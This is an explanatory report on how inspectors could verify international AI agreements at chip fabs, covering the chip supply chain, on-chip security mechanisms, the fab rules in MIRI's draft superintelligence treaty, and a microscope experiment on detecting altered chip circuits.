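# Inspecting semiconductor fabs to verify agreements on AI chips

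## What inspectors would have to confirm in a chip factory

Fab inspection is a proposed way to check whether states are complying with an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). A fab, or fabrication plant, is a factory that makes chips on silicon discs. Only a few fabs can make the specialised chips that the most capable AI systems run on. Inspectors from other states or an international body would enter these fabs and compare what they find with what the host state has declared.

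Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list three claims for inspectors to check: that the factory builds the security functions required by the agreement into its chips, that it has the manufacturing capacity it claims, and that it does not produce or distribute chips without authorisation. Unauthorised production would include making chips of a kind, in a number or for a customer that the agreement forbids. Inspectors would use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, which compare recorded receipts, stocks, losses and shipments with what is physically present. Scher and Thiergart rate all this as highly feasible within a year, assuming governments badly want it to happen. But they describe the method in only two sentences and a short note, and most of the practical questions remain open.

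No international regime of this kind appears to exist. As of April 2026, international proposals for controlling AI hardware were still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) classifies the measures in eight proposals and finds that seven would station inspectors where the chips run, while only three would inspect the factories that make them.

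### From design file to shipped chip

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but own no fabs. They send the finished layout to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by its customers, the largest being TSMC of Taiwan. The layout is a data file that gives the position of every shape on every layer of the chip. Inspectors would want the file's hash, a short string of characters computed from its contents, which changes if anyone alters a single shape. They could compare it with the hash of the approved design to tell whether the foundry received the same file. This check is limited because the foundry then adjusts the shapes so that they print correctly, and the adjusted data no longer match the customer's file.

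A workshop uses the adjusted data to make the mask set, the patterned plates from which the fab prints the chip's layers. An advanced chip needs dozens of plates, and each set is specific to one design. Each plate has its own number, and the fab stores it between uses and logs each time it goes into a machine. A complete mask inventory is therefore close to a list of everything the fab is equipped to print.

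The printing happens on wafers, silicon discs usually 300 mm across that each hold many chips. Wafers move around the fab in sealed carriers of up to 25, and the factory's control software records which machine handled each carrier, with which mask and at what time. A wafer of advanced chips takes about three months or longer to go through the fab. The same records show the number of wafer starts, the wafers that enter production in a given period, which is the usual measure of a fab's capacity. A fab can run below its capacity, so an inspector checking a capacity claim has to count machines as well as read the records.

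Once a wafer is finished, an electrical tester touches each die (one chip, before packaging) with fine probes and stores a map of the ones that work. The share that work is the yield, which an inspector needs to convert a number of wafers into a number of chips. The failed dies should also exist somewhere as scrap. Dies that partly work complicate the count, because chip companies often switch off the faulty sections and sell the rest as a cheaper product.

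The next stop is a packaging plant, which may belong to another company in another country. A saw there cuts the wafer into dies, and the plant's records should show whether each good die was mounted, stored or scrapped. An AI die also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes as stacks of fast memory chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes how TSMC places the die and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. The stacks give inspectors a second way to count chips, because each product uses a fixed number of them and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make them. If a plant has received memory for far more chips than it has in stock or has shipped, it would have to account for the difference.

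After a final test, the finished chip leaves with a serial number and a shipping record that names the recipient, which is often not a data centre. Nvidia's 2026 annual report, as summarised in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet as contractors, and firms of this sort build the chips into boards and servers. Inspectors checking for unauthorised distribution therefore have to follow chips well beyond the factory. For this reason, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call for chain-of-custody rules that require each firm to document what it received and to whom it passed it on.

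### On-chip measures

Location reporting is an on-chip measure that limits how far a chip can be from a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light covers 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds and the signal has to travel both ways, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 km. The chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number of its own, so the server can identify it. Scher and Thiergart see this key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could make a different device reply in the chip's place.

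Under a licensing scheme, a chip would run for a set time or a set amount of computation and then stop until a regulator signed a new licence. The licence could arrive on a physical drive, so the chip would need no internet connection. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie that would spread about 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each counting down an allowance. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent, to a chip like Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion.

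A tamper response is a physical defence. In one version, an enclosure surrounds the AI chip and a small secure processor, and the chip destroys itself if somebody tries to break in.

What a fab inspector can learn about each of these features depends on whether the masks print it or it is added later. The masks can print counters, licence-checking circuits and mask ROM, a memory whose contents are part of the printed pattern. Petrie's blocks keep their public keys in mask ROM, where software updates cannot replace them. These keys are used to check that a licence is genuine, and they are not secret. Each chip's private key has to come later, because a mask prints the same pattern on every die. Typically a tester burns the key into tiny fuses on the die, or the chip generates it from random electrical noise.

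Firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip, is also installed after the wafer leaves the fab, and its maker can change it at any time. Scher and Thiergart think that firmware updates might add licensing to existing chips, but that this is very unlikely to be secure against a state unless the chips are also monitored by cameras or similar means. Ansari has a similar worry about the counters already in H100 chips, which were meant for debugging and which firmware can access. Tamper enclosures come later still, since a technician could fit one after fabrication or even in the data centre.

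An inspector who has seen only the fab can establish, at best, that the chips contain the circuits for a required mechanism. To learn whether those circuits are switched on, whether the firmware is the approved version and who else holds a copy of the keys, the inspector has to visit the test floor, the packaging plant and the company that signs the firmware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists fab inspections as a way to check chip numbers and authorised designs, and has a separate item for verifying that new chips contain the required mechanisms.

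Most of these mechanisms are not ready. Ansari grades 20 of them and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. On-chip metering of computation, for example, still needs research, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough chips have it. An inspection regime starting now could check capacity and production, but few on-chip measures.

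### Kinds of inspection

A declared site is a factory that a state has reported to the inspecting body. Inspectors make routine visits to declared sites on an agreed timetable. These visits suit checks on things that change slowly, like the number of machines or the floor plan. They may also work surprisingly well in a fab, because wafers spend so long on the line that every batch of advanced chips would be in the building during at least one monthly visit. Inspectors would still have to recognise what is on a half-finished wafer, which is a separate problem. For a short-notice visit to a declared site, inspectors give perhaps a day's warning, which leaves the operator less time to prepare.

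Neither kind of visit works well for goods that can be removed in an afternoon. These need continuous monitoring, in which resident inspectors, cameras or controlled exits keep a site under permanent observation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines a combination of measures for leading fabs, but presents it as hypothetical and not as a policy suggestion. The fabs would report their AI chips and chip-making machines. Inspectors would check the building against its declared design, search for undeclared machines, and monitor the exits for chips, machines and construction items, presumably because tracking what builders bring in would reveal any expansion of the plant.

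All of this assumes that the inspecting body knows where the factory is. If someone suspects a violation at a site the state never declared, inspectors need a different legal right, called a challenge inspection, to go there. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would also put chip production under monitoring, would let its governing council approve such inspections.

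### Fabs compared with data centres

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists fab inspections and data-centre inspections as separate methods. Fab inspectors would determine how many chips the plant makes and whether the chips meet the agreed hardware rules. Data-centre inspectors would assess the facility's size and whether it follows the rules for hardware, safety and security.

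Inspectors can't easily tell what chips will be used to compute by visiting either a fab or a data centre. Harack and colleagues point out that a rival state can learn only a limited amount from even detailed knowledge of a data centre's scale and hardware, since the same machines can do many different jobs. Inspectors in a data centre can add other checks, such as measuring power use or rerunning a declared job to see whether the result matches, but chips still in a fab have no jobs to check yet.

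Fab inspectors can observe chips made after inspections begin, but they learn nothing about the many chips that customers already own. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, judges that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold and distributed, which seems right. According to Scher and Thiergart, newly made chips would take more than a year to replace a large part of the existing stock.

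Even if the serial number of every chip in a data centre's racks matches the register, an inspector there cannot tell whether the fab made another batch that went elsewhere.

### How few plants there are

The strongest practical argument for inspecting fabs is that there are so few of them. The notes to the 2025 draft treaty put TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips, the processors that do the computing, at about 90 per cent. Most AI chips were made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which the notes say probably runs at only two or three plants. Advanced packaging is just as concentrated, with TSMC holding roughly 90 per cent of the market in 2025 according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints. A body with a few dozen inspectors could plausibly keep people at all of these sites year-round, but not at all of the world's data centres.

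Concentration also helps with undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a secret fab could not produce frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too big and complex to build covertly. They also argue that states could, as a last resort, halt production at the handful of sites that matter. They expect the argument about secret fabs to weaken if dangerous AI systems come to need less computing power, since smaller and simpler plants would then be enough.

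Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. Most of what a leading fab makes is for phones, computers and networking equipment. Inspectors there could see the trade secrets of companies that have nothing to do with the agreement, so they would need rules for managed access, which let them check a claim while the host shields unrelated secrets. A packaging plant has far more AI chips per square metre and handles products for fewer companies outside the agreement. But the masks and wafer records are in the fab, so inspectors would have to visit both.

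The list of plants to inspect will also change. Nvidia's Rubin generation moves to a three-nanometre process, which uses different production lines. According to the notes to the draft treaty, China has an emerging supply chain of its own that already produces some notable AI chips, so inspectors who visited only TSMC would miss part of the world's production.

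## The draft agreement on superintelligence and its rules for chip production

Article VI of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains draft treaty language for inspecting fabs. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the race towards more capable AI, published the draft in November 2025. It would ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until someone can show how to build it safely. Training such a system would take thousands of specialised chips, so many of the draft's checks concern hardware. Article V would require existing AI chips to be gathered in declared data centres, Article VI covers the making and selling of new ones, and Article VII covers what the chips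 compute.

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and track chips, and each Council member could veto the Technical Body's decisions. One passage of the commentary refers instead to an International Superintelligence Agency, probably a remnant of another draft. The 2026 conference version omits the appendices, which contain Article VI. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, shortens Article VI to a few sentences, omits the limit on annual output, and describes the halt on production differently.

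### Which plants come under monitoring

Paragraph 1 covers every plant that makes, or potentially could make, AI chips and related hardware. A fab that now makes only phone processors may therefore be covered if it has the machines to make AI chips. The technical body would monitor the fabrication of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory, followed by testing, packaging and assembly. It would then track each chip through sale and transfer until the chip is installed in a declared data centre.

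The drafters start at fabrication mainly because that stage has so few suppliers. Scher and Thiergart (Scher is also a drafter) give another reason, which is that a lost or stolen chip is hard to find because it looks like any other computer hardware from a distance. If inspectors first counted chips at the data centre, they could not know how many had gone missing on the way. Starting earlier than the fab would probably add less. Scher and Thiergart doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Both proposals make an exception for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest layers of advanced chips and come from a single company, ASML.

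Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, whose disputed status would make it difficult for it to sign a treaty led by China and the United States. The draft agreement follows a precedent from nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could give inspectors access to TSMC's fabs.

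### Halts and limits on output

Paragraph 2 requires a plant to stop making AI chips if the technical body cannot track them or has not yet begun to. The halt lasts until the body declares the monitoring acceptable. A host state therefore loses output while it delays access, which gives it a reason to let inspectors in. The rule also seems open to abuse, because either Council member could apparently use its veto to prolong a halt at a plant in the other's territory by refusing to accept the monitoring there as adequate.

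The full text requires fabs that inspectors cannot monitor to stop producing AI chips, though they could still make other chips, such as phone processors. In MIRI's shorter account, the fab itself shuts down. Confirming that a running fab makes no AI chips would require monitoring it, so if the host state refuses access, inspectors can verify only a complete shutdown.

Under paragraph 7, the Council may also limit how many AI chips are made each year. The limit should leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, while preventing any state from stockpiling chips to use after leaving the agreement. If 20 million chips were in use and each lasted four years, replacement alone would require 5 million new chips a year.

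A limit on output does not limit capacity, though. A state whose fabs could make three times their quota could obey the rule for years and then triple its output as soon as it left the agreement. It would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the other members could act to keep it from retaining the means to build superintelligence. But a wafer of advanced chips takes only about three months to make. To know how fast a state could increase its chip supply, inspectors therefore have to check capacity as well as output.

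A limit on the number of chips would also achieve little if each generation were much faster than the last. Article VIII therefore restricts research into more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them.

### Sales of chips and chipmaking machines

The rules for a sale depend on the goods and the buyer. "Advanced" chips here are those made on a 28-nanometre process or finer.

| Goods | Buyer in a member state | Buyer elsewhere |
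|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Machines for making AI chips | Consensus of the Executive Council | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips, and machines for making them | No restriction | Authorisation and tracking |

The rules are stricter for machines than for chips because an AI chip is useful for a few years, while a production line can turn out new chips for many years. The drafters worry about a state that joins, builds up a chip industry with imported machines, and then leaves. Before approving a sale, the Council would have to judge how likely the buyer is to do this or to divert the machines.

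The last two rows of the table overlap. The same lithography machine can print AI chips and phone processors, so a member state could avoid restriction by describing its purchase as equipment for phone chips. The definitions would have to close this gap, or inspectors would have to check afterwards what the machine printed.

If Taiwan stayed formally outside the agreement, every new machine for TSMC's fabs there would face a presumption of denial under a strict reading of the rules. To avoid this, the special arrangement would have to treat Taiwan as a member for trade as well as for inspections.

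### What the annexes would have to settle

Article VI gives inspectors a mandate but no procedure for carrying it out. Notes in brackets leave three things to an annex that has not been written: the monitoring methods, the precise list of monitored activities, and the definitions of AI chips, production facilities and "relevant hardware".

Defining an AI chip may be the hardest of these tasks. The draft's working definition covers chips designed primarily for AI, and possibly chips designed for other purposes that can do the same work. The draft acknowledges that no clear line separates AI chips from the rest. For data centres, it avoids the problem by using a threshold of computing power. Monitoring applies to any connected group of AI chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, and to any other hardware that could run AI at that scale. This doesn't help in a fab, where the chips on a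 wafer are not yet connected to anything, so inspectors would have to decide for each type of chip whether it counts.

The draft's commentary gives mixed assessments of how difficult this would be. The drafters compare fabs with the missile plants covered by a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, where inspectors could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile. They consider chips harder because a chip's appearance reveals little about its function or power. But a few paragraphs later, they say today's AI chips are easy to distinguish from phone chips because AI chips have large high-bandwidth memory and circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI.

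Both statements can be true, because the second test requires looking inside the chip. The matrix circuits are visible in the layout, or under a microscope once a laboratory has opened the chip. High-bandwidth memory can't help inspectors identify AI chips in the fab, because it is attached to the die only later, at the packaging plant. A definition that relied on this memory would also miss any AI chip designed to work without it.

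The drafters expect chip designs to change, so the definition would need regular revision. If delay would be a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change some rules for 30 days. These include the limits on training and the size of the clusters that need monitoring, but not the definitions in Article VI. A new kind of chip could therefore be in production for some time before the ordinary procedure extended the definition to cover it.

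### Other proposals for inspecting fabs

The published alternatives do little to fill in the missing procedure. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of fab inspections as "High", but this means only that they know of no major technological hurdle. They assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they treat work that might occupy thousands of people as easy. They call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their ratings.

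*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, which Scher wrote with two other drafters of the agreement, rates the same method only "Medium", meaning that it would take significant effort to put into practice. The rating is probably lower because the later paper includes effort that the earlier one excluded by assumption. *Technical Requirements* rates detecting the construction of new fabs "High" and verifying that new chips carry their on-chip measures "Low", a grade for methods that lack even working prototypes.

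In an early statement of the idea, Wasil and colleagues (2024) class fab inspections as an access-dependent method, which works only if the host state grants access. They want to detect unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres, but do not list unauthorised chip production. A fab inspection would therefore presumably provide supporting evidence, by showing how many chips are available to fill a hidden data centre.

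### What a count of new chips adds

Suppose inspectors have confirmed that the world's plants have made 5 million AI chips since monitoring began. Declared data centres have registered 4.8 million of them, another 150,000 are in warehouses or on the road, and inspectors have certified the destruction of 40,000. That leaves 10,000 chips. Some of these may be in small clusters, which owners may keep outside the declared sites as long as they stay within the 16-chip limit. But if the other figures are right, nobody can have hidden more than 10,000 new chips. In general:

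*hidden new chips ≤ chips made − chips registered − chips in stock or transit − chips destroyed*

The first number on the right has to come from the factories. To keep the last number accurate, Article V treats broken or surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

The bound has to be tight to be of much use. The draft agreement prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, which would take 16 H100s two years, according to the paper that proposes it. That is about 11,700 days for a single chip, so a thousand hidden H100s could pass the limit in 12 days, and 10,000 in just over one, if their owner could run them together as efficiently.

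Crossing the limit would not by itself be disastrous, because the drafters set it below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous. According to MIRI, an estimated 30 or so models had already exceeded it more than tenfold by 2025. But a thousand chips are 0.02 per cent of 5 million, and it is doubtful that anyone could count production that precisely. If inspectors had to estimate the number of chips from the number of wafers, an error of 1 per cent in the total would be 50,000 chips. A count with that error could rule out a secret data centre with several hundred thousand new chips, but not one with a few thousand.

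### Chips made before monitoring began

The inequality covers only new chips. Working out how many AI chips there should be in total also requires knowing how many existed when counting began, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

Fabs keep old production records, and inspectors could use them to estimate how many chips existed on the first day. But the chips' owners have since resold some, scrapped others and moved many more, often without leaving a record that an inspector could check. Inspectors therefore couldn't tell from the records whether somebody had hidden a missing chip before the first inspection or thrown it away. The production records would give them an upper limit on the number of hidden chips, but that limit would include every chip they had not yet found.

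The drafters argue in the conference version that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They are replying to people who think the old chips hardly matter because new ones will soon outnumber them. The drafters' argument seems right, since 10,000 hidden chips can train the same model whether the declared stock is one million or a hundred million. In 2025, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, but the agreement would slow this growth. If the Council held output close to replacement level, the old chips would remain a large share of the total for years, and with research into faster chips restricted, they would stay competitive until they wore out.

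Factory inspections therefore have to be accompanied by a separate search for existing chips. Article V gives each state 120 days to find its larger clusters, register them and move them into declared sites. The drafters expect data centres with 100,000 H100s to be easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They also reject a purely voluntary register, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

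### Shutting fabs down

If monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible, the drafters' fallback would be a ban on making new AI chips. *Technical Requirements* describes a similar plan, called a Chip Production Moratorium, which would pause production worldwide. As a last resort, a state might impose the moratorium alone.

It is much easier to verify that a fab has stopped production than that it is staying under a limit. Nobody has to estimate yields or agree on what an AI chip is, because the permitted number of wafers is zero. Other states can monitor the plant through satellite images and its electricity use, so the owner gives away few trade secrets. *Technical Requirements* accordingly rates verified shutdown "High", one grade above fab inspections. An idle plant can restart, so monitoring has to continue. Under paragraph 3 of Article VI, it ends only after the technical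 body has overseen the plant's closure or conversion to other uses.

Only a complete shutdown has these advantages. The drafters' fallback would let fabs keep making other chips, and they accept that inspectors would still have to confirm that no AI chips were among them. Such a fab would look much the same from outside as it did before. Governments would have to choose between banning only AI chips, which requires inspectors inside the fab, and shutting down all production, which outsiders can check. A shutdown would be very costly, since most of the lost output would be processors for phones, computers and networks.

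Stopping the advanced packaging plants and the high-bandwidth memory lines might be better, since they depend far more on AI chips and makers of other chips would suffer much less. But the fabs could still make AI dies and store them, and a state that later broke the agreement could presumably get a packaging line running sooner than a new fab.

Even a complete shutdown would leave existing chips in place. The MIRI researchers appear to have changed their emphasis on these chips. The moratorium plan started from the possibility that the hardware for dangerous AI did not exist yet, in which case controls on existing chips would be helpful but perhaps not necessary. That premise becomes harder to defend with each further year of production. The draft agreement, published later the same year as the plan, made finding existing chips one of its main tasks.

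A shutdown would give states more time to respond if the agreement collapsed. The conference version estimates that if states dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it would take to train superintelligence. The drafters still prefer monitored production because they think tracking is feasible and do not want to lose the benefits of new chips for uses that the agreement allows.

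### Cost and political will

The drafters admit that their agreement would give up some useful AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and that governments already take strict precautions against far smaller risks, for example in the nuclear industry. This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks the danger is remote. It is also an argument for the agreement as a whole, and the commentary on Article VI includes no estimate of the cost of halting or limiting chip production.

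The drafters acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, but they expect that to change if leaders come to understand the risks. MIRI adds that many policies gain support suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. In the meantime, it suggests that the two countries move in stages. They would first track AI hardware within their own borders and begin research on verification. Later they would exchange information about their hardware and test verification methods together, before agreeing to binding limits.

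A staged approach is easier to begin, but the fabs would keep producing chips throughout. The drafters warn that delay spreads AI hardware and makes it harder to track, and this also applies to their own stages. Domestic tracking from the first stage would reduce the problem but not solve it, because each country would have to rely on records the other had kept without foreign inspectors present.

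## An experiment in comparing finished chips with their approved design

Inspectors could check whether a fab has built the agreed security functions into its chips by taking some chips apart and comparing their circuits with the approved design. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 security conference paper by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, tested this method on four real chips. The researchers were looking for hardware Trojans, malicious changes to a chip's circuits that might shut it down on command or leak information. The same method could reveal a change that disabled one of the agreed security functions.

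Chip companies already knew the basic technique, but *Unlocking Hardware Security*, a talk by Walendy, e7p and Becker about the same experiment, says that comprehensive public case studies were missing. Outsiders therefore had little evidence of how often the method works or how long it takes.

Moos had designed the four chips as part of his doctoral research, so the team had both the chips and their design files. The chips were made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes, all much older than the ones used for today's AI chips.

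Nobody can add a circuit to a finished chip, so one group, the red team, instead altered ten cells at random positions in each design file. A cell is a small standard circuit, such as a logic gate, that designers use as a building block. The blue team then had to find where the chips differed from the files, without knowing where to look.

In four of the ten places, the altered file showed a filler cell, which only pads empty space, where the chip had a working logic cell. To the blue team, this looked as if the fab had added a circuit. In the other six, the file showed a different logic cell from the one on the chip, as if the fab had swapped one for another. Across all four chips, the red team altered 40 of 3.4 million cells, or about one in 85,000.

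### From chip to verdict

The cells lie in the bottom layer of a chip, underneath its metal wiring, so the team approached them from the back. They milled away most of the silicon and etched off the rest with a chemical to reach the cells, which destroys the chip. A scanning electron microscope then photographed the surface in overlapping tiles, and software stitched them together. The picture of the 65-nanometre chip consists of 4,225 images, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*.

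The next step was to align the picture with the design file. The picture was a mirror image because it was taken from the back of the chip, and the stitching had distorted it slightly into a trapezoid. After correcting for both, the software could use the coordinates in the file to find each cell in the picture and cut it out.

The software then ran two checks. It searched the supposed filler cells for vias, the small vertical connections that a logic cell has and a filler cell lacks. It also compared each logic cell with a reference image of the type given by its label. Some types look very similar, so the team also wrote a version that compared only the pattern of vias.

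This comparison needs little of the design. The design files in the team's public dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, contain only the outlines of the cells and anonymous labels showing which cells are of the same type. They leave out the wiring, which would reveal many of a designer's secrets. An inspecting body might accept a file like this under managed access, although the images would still show it how the foundry builds its cells. Since ordinary computers can do the analysis, as Walendy and colleagues point out, rival states could each run their own software on the same images.

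### Hits, misses and false alarms

The blue team found 37 of the 40 alterations. The slides by Puschner and colleagues break the results down by chip:

| Process | Cells | Area imaged | Added cells found | Swapped cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
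| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The detection software took another two to five hours per chip. These times do not include preparing the chip or manually reviewing the cells the software flagged.

All three misses were swapped cells on the 28-nanometre chip, where the images were too noisy to separate similar cells. That chip had only six swaps, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from roughly 12 to 88 per cent. Real alterations might be easier to detect, because each one in the test was a single isolated cell. Disabling a security function would often involve changing several cells, and inspectors would need to find only one. If the software had a 50 per cent chance of missing each of five swapped cells, independently, it would miss all five about 3 per cent of the time. But if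 a fab made the same swap five times, the software might miss all five for the same reason, and changing one well-chosen cell may be enough to disable a security function.

Puschner called the results a cause for "cautious optimism" and described the number of false alarms as very good for so many cells. An inspector might be less comfortable with that number, because on the 28-nanometre chip the software flagged 367 cells and only seven of them were real alterations. A person could look through 367 pictures in a day, but it would be harder to justify accusing a state of cheating based on one blurred cell.

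Checking a second copy of each chip would help rule out false alarms. Dust and debris accounted for 161 of the false alarms on the four chips, and dust doesn't settle in the same place on two copies, whereas an altered mask prints its change at the same spot on every die. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum also expect better results from a clean room, microscopes built for imaging chips, and machine learning.

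### What the images leave out

The team photographed only the cells, so it would have missed a change confined to the wiring above them. To check the wiring, a laboratory would have to photograph each layer, then strip it off to expose the next. Harack and colleagues describe this as possible in theory for an advanced chip but are unsure that it is feasible.

The pictures also would not show a chip's firmware or whether somebody had kept a copy of its private key. Some processors contain protected areas, called trusted execution environments, which can prove to a distant user what code they are running. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, warns that current versions are not secure against physical attacks and that their proofs depend on the chip's manufacturer. A chip could match its layout and still give worthless proofs if the manufacturer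 leaked the chip's key.

The experiment also assumed that the original design was trustworthy. Puschner and colleagues distrusted only the fab and the companies that transported the chips, which makes sense for a customer worried about its supplier. Under a treaty, the designer, the fab and the packaging plant might all answer to the same government. If the designer put a flaw in the approved file, the chip would match the file and pass. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the American standards institute NIST, assesses how serious hardware Trojans become when several parties in the chain work together.

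Somebody would therefore have to review the design before approving it, which may be more work than inspecting the chips. According to the *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), verification may already take up to 80 per cent of the effort in a chip design, and the share of chips that work at the first attempt is the lowest since 2004. Engineers do this verification to find their own mistakes, whereas a treaty reviewer would be looking for something that another engineer had tried to hide.

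### Scaling up to an AI chip

Puschner and colleagues conclude that the method would scale to large chips if the images were good enough. The main difficulty is time. An Nvidia H100 die measures about 814 mm², while the largest area in the experiment was about 2 mm². At the speed the team achieved on its 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years, to photograph the bottom layer of an H100, though thirty microscopes could do it in six weeks.

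That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the same image resolution. The H100 is made with a much finer process, and halving the width of each pixel quadruples the number of pixels, which would raise the estimate from three and a half years to fourteen. Some of the newest processes also run power lines across the back of the chip, where they would block the view of the cells. There would also be more false alarms, about 245,000 if a large AI die had a billion cells and the same error rate as the 28-nanometre chip.

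Inspectors could save most of this time by photographing only the security circuits. Petrie's security blocks would cover around 4 mm² of an H100 if their share of its area matched their 0.5 per cent share of its transistors. One microscope could photograph that area in about six days at the 28-nanometre speed. But inspectors would then miss changes elsewhere that might let the chip bypass the blocks.

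Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic than the Bochum team. They know of no non-destructive way to image a leading chip's tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers, so a state would have to destroy a chip to learn more about it. They accept that laboratories can reliably image simple, single-layer chips made on much older processes. The Bochum experiment suggests that the practical limit for the cell layer is around 28 nanometres with the team's equipment, and presumably lower with better microscopes.

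Newer research has concentrated on reading the images. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) addresses the problem that software trained on one manufacturer's chips often fails on another's, or even on images taken with different microscope settings. More real images could fix this, but companies rarely share them because they reveal chip designs. The researchers generated artificial images from distorted designs and trained a neural network only on those. The network traced the structures in real microscope images accurately, and did better than one trained on the small set of real images. The method covers metal wiring, doped silicon and the layers in between, so it could help with the parts of a chip that the Bochum team did not examine.

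A foreign laboratory could use a network trained this way without learning the original designs, which would be useful to an international inspectorate. But the laboratory would still have to take the chip apart, and better software does little to shorten the years of microscope time.

It may be easier to move the security functions to a chip that inspectors can check. Ansari describes a version of the tamper enclosure in which the secure processor beside the AI chip, called a "guarantee processor", monitors everything that goes in or out. The guarantee processor could be small and made with an older process, where imaging works well. The AI chip could then be as fast as its makers can build it, and inspectors would not have to trust it. Nobody has yet published how much routing all the AI chip's traffic through a second processor would reduce performance. Harack and colleagues expect that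 chips simple enough to inspect will be slower, especially those that handle the connections between AI chips.

### How many chips to test

Imaging a chip tells an inspector only about that chip. Harack and colleagues note that there is no known way to prove two chips are identical, so even if dozens of chips pass inspection, there is no guarantee that the rest would. Inspecting a random sample can still put a likely upper limit on the number of bad chips.

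Suppose a share *p* of all chips is bad. A randomly chosen chip is good with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* randomly chosen chips are all good with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one bad chip is therefore

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

For a random sample to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad chip, the sample size *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*, where *p* is the share of chips that are bad. Inspectors need 299 chips if 1 per cent are bad, and 2,995 if 0.1 per cent are bad.

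These numbers assume that the test always recognises a bad chip. If it misses half of them, as the software did with swapped cells at 28 nanometres, inspectors would need to test 598 chips instead of 299. Imaging 299 chips the size of the 28-nanometre sample would take one microscope about 15 months. Imaging 299 whole H100s would take it over a thousand years, so inspectors could only image small parts of each chip.

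Even a large sample can miss a lot of cheating. If 0.1 per cent of a year's output of 5 million chips were bad, that would be 5,000 chips, more than enough to break the draft agreement's training limit. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 bad chips among 5 million, inspectors would have to test about 15,000.

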